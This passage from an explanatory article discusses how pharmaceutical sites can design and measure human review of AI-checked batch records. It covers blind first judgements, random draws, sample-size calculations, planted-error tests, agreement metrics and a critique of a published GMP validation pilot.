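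A fixed minimum of human checking is easier to defend for sterilisation records, hold times and similar evidence, because a missed error there could harm patients and may never be discovered. The minimum is worthwhile only if people read the pages the model cleared closely enough to find a useful share of the errors it missed.

The argument for a minimum level of human checking is less obvious when the model is more accurate than its reviewers. In breast imaging, one model working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, according to *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's criterion for non-inferiority.

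A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still help by finding errors it misses. Suppose the model catches 95 of 100 errors, while a reviewer working alone catches 80. If the reviewer finds three of the model's five misses, the total rises to 98, but if they find none, reading the pages the model cleared adds nothing. The reviewer's score of 80 does not show which will happen, so the site has to measure how many of the model's misses its reviewers find.

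The reviewer can do more harm by dismissing correct flags. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the 95 correct flags, the site misses nine or ten errors that the model had found, three times as many as the reviewer caught on the cleared pages. A superior model is therefore a stronger reason to make its flags harder to dismiss than to leave pages unread. MASAI took a step in this direction by instructing radiologists to recall the riskiest 1% of cases, although they used their own judgement and recalled only 38.9% of them.

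For US laboratory records, § 211.194(a)(8) requires a second person's review even if the model outperforms everyone in the laboratory.

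## How can a site design the review and show that it works?

To find out how many of the AI's missed errors its reviewers catch, a site needs to record what they find before they see the AI's result and have people read some of the cleared records in full. It can do both during ordinary batch record review. No regulator has published a procedure for this, so the following six steps are one possible design, not an established standard.

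| Step | What existing rules require | What the site chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check listed entries against their source | US law: the quality unit reviews all production records, and a second person reviews original laboratory records | Which production entries a person checks, and how closely |
| 2. Record the person's judgement before showing the AI finding | Nothing | The whole step |
| 3. Show the AI finding and reconcile the two | US law: an investigation of any unexplained discrepancy | The order of work, and who may change a judgement |
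| 4. Send disagreements to a second qualified person | Nothing for production records | The whole step |
| 5. Draw cleared records at random for full review | US law: a review of a representative number of batches at least once a year, which may come after release | A draw before release, and its size |
| 6. Record what the reviewer examined | US law: approval by the quality unit. UK guidance: a signature, a date and a statement on whether there were issues | A list of the evidence the reviewer opened |

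### Before the reviewer sees the AI finding

The list in step 1 protects the most important entries from a false clean report, because a person checks them in every batch. A site can start from eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records*, which lists what a US batch record must contain, including dates, equipment, the weight of each component, laboratory results, labels, and the actual yield as a percentage of theoretical yield. For the batch of 20,000 vials, the site might choose the weight of the active ingredient, the sterilisation record, the hold times, the yield, the laboratory results and every deviation.

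The list should also cover relationships between entries. For the hold time, the reviewer needs an instruction to subtract the time mixing ended from the time filtration started.

To check a value against its source, a reviewer opens the first record of that value. Under the MHRA's *GXP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), the printout from a balance that stores no electronic data is the raw data. The reviewer therefore compares the recorded weight with that printout rather than with a table that software extracted from a scan. Some laboratory records are more useful on a screen than on paper. For example, a reviewer can enlarge the baseline of an on-screen chromatogram (the trace from an instrument that separates and measures ingredients) to look for a small peak, which is not possible on a printout.

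A site has less freedom with laboratory records. When the FDA amended its rules on automated checks in 2008, it declined requests in three comments to let such checks replace the second person in the laboratory too, according to R&D World. The agency reasoned that one person already oversees an automated test while a second reviews the records.

Step 1 takes the most work because people spend the same time on every record, including the many with nothing wrong. Someone also has to update the list whenever the process changes.

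In step 2, the reviewer enters any discrepancies, or states that they found none, and the system locks this judgement before it displays the AI's finding. The experiments on judging first had mixed results, so a site can't assume that this order will improve detection. But it gives the site a record of what each reviewer found without help, which the site can't reconstruct once the reviewer has seen the AI's finding.

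Some software shows the AI's results before the person has made a judgment. The software company SAP advertises a feature that puts AI-generated results on the screen where the QP checks references and signs off, so the QP no longer has to search long documents. A site that wanted the QP to judge first would have to delay that display and would lose some of the time saved.

Even when the AI's finding is hidden, reviewers can guess it if the system puts flagged records at the top of the queue or managers allow more time for them. During this part of the review, the order of records should therefore not depend on the finding, and every record should get the same time allowance. A serious flag, such as a possible sterility failure, should not wait until the reviewer has finished, so the system can send it to someone outside the review who can hold the batch.

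### Reconciling the two results

After the reviewer has locked in a judgement, the system shows the AI finding. Either can flag a problem that the other did not, and the reviewer opens the source for each difference. ISPE similarly recommends that, for AI-assisted release, the reviewer or QP confirm the facts and the AI's citations lead back to the source records. When the AI reports no problems, it has none to cite, so the reviewer relies on the work done in step 1.

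The rules should be stricter for withdrawing a discrepancy than for adding one. A reviewer who missed a discrepancy that the AI flagged can add it. A reviewer who wants to withdraw a discrepancy because the AI did not report it should have to give a reason from the source record and get a second person's consent. Otherwise, a reviewer could discard a real error because the AI missed it.

When a reviewer wants to dismiss an AI flag, the second person in step 4 also makes that decision, so one reviewer's mistake is not enough to dismiss a correct flag. To keep the second person from deferring to the reviewer or the AI, the system can present the evidence and both conclusions without showing which came from the AI.

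Having a second person check each flag that a reviewer wants to dismiss takes staff time and can delay release. If reviewers want to dismiss 12 flags a month and each check takes half an hour, the step adds six hours of work a month. An AI that raises many false flags would add much more.

### Random draws and the review record

In step 5, a computer gives each cleared record a one-in-ten chance of a full review. It selects the records after the first reviewer has locked in a judgement, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be fully reviewed.

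The draw catches few errors before release. If 2 of 180 cleared records in a given month contain an error outside the listed entries, there is a 19% chance that the draw will include at least one of them, and on average nine out of ten such records will still ship. Over 12 months at the same rate, the chance of drawing at least one rises to 92%. The draw is therefore mainly useful for measuring what the AI and the fixed checks miss.

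Finding an error the AI missed can create far more work than checking the sample, because § 211.192 in the eCFR extends the investigation to other batches that may share the problem. If the AI overlooked a missing signature because of a new form layout, the site would have good reason to recheck every record cleared since the layout changed.

For step 6, the MHRA guidance asks for a positive statement on whether the review found issues, together with the date and the reviewer's signature. A site that wants to show how the review worked needs more:

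- the version of the checklist and the source records that the reviewer opened
- the first judgement and the time at which the system locked it
- the AI finding, with the version of the model and its instructions
- every change after the AI finding appeared, with the reason and the second person's decision
- whether the computer drew the record for full review

The system can log most of this automatically. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* already addresses whom a batch record should name when automated equipment does the work, but a name alone doesn't show what the person looked at.

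Someone must then read the logs. *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a comparison by the consultancy ProPharma, reports that the draft would require independent staff to review audit trails under procedures that define who reviews what, when and how. Even so, reviewers of AI outputs who know that the system counts opened pages can click through all of them without reading.

### The hours for 200 records a month

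A consultancy's account on Mondaq describes a team of six in one company's quality department who manually searched scanned release documents, often hundreds of pages long, for the phrases needed to confirm approval.

In an illustrative example, a site reviews 200 batch records a month, and its AI flags 20 of them. Every record gets a fixed minimum review, which takes two hours. The flagged records and 18 randomly drawn cleared records get a full review, which takes five hours including the minimum.

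| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every record | 200 × 5 | 1,000 |
| Review of flagged records only | 20 × 5 | 100 |
| Fixed minimum, plus full review of flagged and drawn records | (200 × 2) + (38 × 3) | 514 |

If one person can spend 130 hours a month on reviews, the first arrangement needs about eight people, the second needs one, and the third needs four. In the third, the fixed minimum takes 400 of the 514 hours, the flagged records take 60, and the random draw takes 54. Cancelling the draw would therefore save only about a tenth of the total.

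The total doesn't include the second person's work on disagreements. It also assumes that the same reviewer continues with a drawn record after the first two hours. If a colleague starts the record from the beginning instead, each drawn record takes five more hours rather than three, which adds 36 hours. The colleague can also find mistakes in the first reviewer's work on the listed entries.

The hours don't show whether the shorter review is good enough. The PIC/S draft revision of Annex 11 says that a computerised system which replaces a manual operation should not increase the overall risk of the process. A site could test this before it cuts any hours. For three months, people would read all 600 records in full without seeing the AI findings, while the AI processed the same records.

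Suppose the readers and the AI together find 30 errors: 21 in entries on the fixed list, six elsewhere in records the AI flagged, and three elsewhere in records the AI cleared. The reduced procedure would probably have caught the first 27 and missed the other three, unless the random draw included them. The quality unit can then examine those three and decide whether to add their entries to the list. The trial would postpone a saving of about 1,460 hours, and it can't detect errors that both the readers and the AI missed.

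Even with good results, the legal question about a smaller review under § 211.192 would remain open.

### How many entries a random check needs

Before it looks for missed errors, a site should work out how large a sample it needs to have a good chance of seeing one. If a share *p* of cleared entries contains an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

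*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln (1 − *p*)

At an error rate of 0.2%, the required sample is 1,497 entries. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a close estimate of 1,500. The formula assumes a very large supply of entries, so the earlier set of 9,800 cleared entries with 20 errors would need fewer, about 1,360.

The calculation also assumes that the person recognises every error in the sample. If the person recognises only 80% of them, the site needs about 1,870 entries instead of 1,500.

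A small sample will often contain no errors even when errors are present in the outputs it was drawn from. The table shows how often this happens at an error rate of 0.2%. The last column gives the highest error rate consistent with an error-free sample of that size, at 95% confidence.

| Entries in the sample | Chance of a clean sample if the error rate is 0.2% | Error rate that a clean sample can't rule out |
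|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 82% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 0.2% |

A clean check of 50 entries therefore proves very little, because this could easily happen even if one entry in 100 were wrong.

The 18 records in the monthly draw contain 1,500 entries each, or 27,000 in total. This is many more than the formula requires, but the entries are not independent. Those in the same record come from the same operators, forms and scans, so their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of entries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of entries per record and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same record. The 27,000 entries are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones if the correlation is only 0.01, and to about 360 if it is 0.05.

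The site can avoid this problem by drawing 1,500 single entries from many records, but an isolated entry wouldn't reveal a long hold time. Checking whole records finds such errors, but the sample size must then be counted in records instead of entries. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty record when 1% of cleared records are faulty, the site needs to draw 299 cleared records, the same number as in the earlier vial example. At 18 records a month, this takes almost 17 months. A site that wants an answer sooner must draw more records at the start or plant errors.

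### Testing reviewers with known errors

A site can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by giving them records with known errors. Manufacturers do this in visual inspection. According to *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, companies should requalify inspectors each year with samples from a library of defects, and account for factors such as fatigue, inspection time and the difficulty of the defect. A quality unit could keep a similar library of record errors, including wrong dates, missing signatures, transposed digits and hold times over the limit.

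The site should plant errors only in copies of old records, never in live GMP records. The MHRA guidance requires data to be accurate and original, and a planted weight would be neither. If the site forgot to remove it, the false value could affect the release of a real batch or start an investigation into an event that never happened. An altered copy doesn't qualify as a "true copy", which must contain the same information as the original, so the site should keep the test copies and their signatures outside its GMP archive.

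Reviewers will try harder if they know they are taking a test. The site can reduce this effect by telling them that the training queue contains both altered and unaltered copies, without saying which are which. To remove the effect completely, the site would have to make the training queue look like the real one, and then it must take great care to keep the two queues separate.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones. According to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, whether a vial's defect is artificial matters less than whether the test set represents the real product. For records, the safest errors to plant are those that the site has found in past batches and can transfer to other copies. If the site also uses the copies to test its model, it should fully justify any generated data under the PIC/S draft of Annex 22.

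A test of reviewers who work with AI needs copies of records with an error that the AI flags, copies with an error that the AI reports as clean, and copies with no error. The site then compares how many errors reviewers find after a false clean report with how many they find in similar copies without any AI result. Suppose they find 80 of 100 without AI and 60 of 100 after a false clean report. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32. With only 20 errors in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about −8 to 48, and the site couldn't tell whether the false clean report had any effect.

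If the site uses the six-step procedure, the test can also show where the harm arises. It separates reviewers who miss the error on their own, in their first judgement, from those who record it but then follow the AI and withdraw it after seeing the clean report.

Such tests take a lot of reviewers' time. If each copy contains two errors and takes two hours to review, a test with 100 errors requires 50 copies and 100 hours. Errors this frequent would also make reviewers unusually alert, because of the prevalence effect. If only one copy in five contains a single error and the rest contain none, the test is more realistic but requires 500 copies and 1,000 hours, as much time as a month of full reviews.

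The results are a better measure of the team than of any one person. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the site should not rank its staff on such figures. A test also measures performance only on the day it is taken, and the guidance on automated inspection likewise calls qualification a snapshot.

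ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests testing how reviewers handle pressure to agree. It mentions "mystery shopping" exercises, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. In a batch review, when a reviewer correctly reports that a hold time exceeded its limit, the training system could confidently state that it was within the limit. A reviewer who keeps the finding gives stronger evidence of independent judgment than one who agrees with a correct flag.

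### What agreement, overrides and review times can show

Tests with planted errors are occasional, but the review itself produces figures every day. These figures take little effort to collect but are easy to misread.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the first judgement and the AI finding | A sudden change in the AI, the reviewers or the records | Which of the two was right |
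| Share of flags that reviewers reject | The rate of false alarms, if a second person confirms the rejections | Errors in cleared records |
| Share of clearances that reviewers overturn | Errors that the AI missed and a person found | Errors that both missed |
| Judgements changed after the AI finding appears | How much the AI influences reviewers | Whether the changes were right |
| Review time | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the record | Whether a long review was careful |

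High agreement between the reviewer and the AI means little when most records are clean. In the labour example, a reviewer who declared all 200 records free of errors without opening any would agree with the AI on 180, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so this reviewer would score 0. But kappa doesn't measure who is right, and a reviewer who copied the AI's answer every time would score 1.

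A site should also track override rates separately for flags and clearances. If reviewers reject 12 of the 20 flags and find an error in one of the 180 cleared records, the combined rate of 6.5% hides the high rate of false alarms and the missed error. In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to log each override with its reason, which lets the site see whether reviewers reject flags after checking the source or because they are tired of them.

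A reviewer who signs a 112-page record after four minutes has not read it properly. A long review time is weaker evidence of a proper reading, because a record can stay open while the reviewer is away. Comparing times for records the AI cleared and records it flagged is more informative under the six-step procedure, because reviewers don't know the AI finding during the first two hours. They should spend about as long on both kinds, apart from extra time for problems they find themselves. If they consistently finish cleared records much faster, they may be guessing the AI finding or seeing it early.

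Managers must then act on what they find. Very short reviews may come from a workload that no one could handle properly, in which case disciplining the fastest reviewer would not fix the problem. In its guidance, the ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

All of these figures need a breakdown by site and product. In the case Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online, the packaging site's missing high-risk ratings became visible only when someone compared sites. Averages can hide a similar failure. Suppose a test contains 180 planted errors from a large site and 20 from a small one, and the AI finds 171 of the large site's errors and nine of the small site's. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity is 95% at the large site and 45% at the small one.

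Breaking results down by product requires more data. If the site wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error in each of five product groups when the error rate is 0.2%, it needs about 1,500 entries from each group, or 7,500 in total. Tracking more groups also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 combinations of site and product has a 5% chance of exceeding its warning limit by chance alone, about one will trigger a warning in an ordinary month.

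### A measured pilot in validation work

Few published pilots report measurements of people working with AI on GMP tasks. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes one that covers validation documents and deviations but not batch records. The pilot used about 650 written requirements for computer systems and 120 deviation records, all from anonymised older reports. The AI ran in a separate test environment, so its output could not affect live records.

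In the first of two projects, a language model compared each requirement with existing tests and suggested which test would verify it. In the second, a model built from many decision trees rated deviations as minor, major or critical. Experts could accept, modify or reject each suggestion. They saw a confidence range and a "rationale card" that listed the features that most influenced the result. Quality assurance staff then independently reviewed outputs with a confidence below 0.8 and those in the highest risk tier.

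Amin compared 12 work cycles without AI and 12 with it. The average cycle was 32% shorter with AI (95% confidence interval 25% to 38%), and the share of packages that needed rework fell by about 38%. For deviations, the experts agreed with a consensus of quality assurance staff on 90% of the 120 records with AI, up from 82% without it. Kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.86 (given as 0.85 elsewhere in the paper).

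These results suggest that AI can save time and make ratings more consistent, at least on one software platform. They are weaker evidence that the ratings were correct. Amin doesn't explain how the quality assurance staff reached their consensus, or whether they had seen the AI's suggestions first. If they had, the AI could have shifted both the experts' ratings and the standard in the same direction. The paper doesn't describe assigning cycles at random, and each group had only 12. One of the classifier's inputs was the length of the deviation's description, which may depend more on the writer than on the risk.

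The pilot also tested removing some of the safeguards. Kappa was 0.74 for the AI without human review, slightly above the 0.71 for people alone but well below the result for the two together. These comparisons used only 30 deviations per condition. Hiding the rationale cards reduced acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 11 percentage points, which Amin interprets as evidence that explanations increase reviewers' confidence. But the acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, and the cards may have persuaded experts to accept wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

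The quality assurance check depended partly on the AI's confidence. If the model rated a serious deviation as minor with high confidence, and the deviation was outside the highest risk tier, it would have gone to an expert but not to the quality assurance staff. Amin reports 24% fewer serious misclassifications with AI, but doesn't separate errors people made alone from those they made after a wrong suggestion.

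Amin's framework would withdraw a model from use if its accuracy fell by more than 10%, or if experts overrode it more than 20% of the time in two consecutive cycles. In one package of 180 requirements, experts edited 28% of the top suggestions and rejected 9%. If an edit counts as an override, the override rate for that package was well above 20%. The framework sets no lower limit on overrides, so if experts began to accept every suggestion, the override rate would be zero and the model would stay in use.
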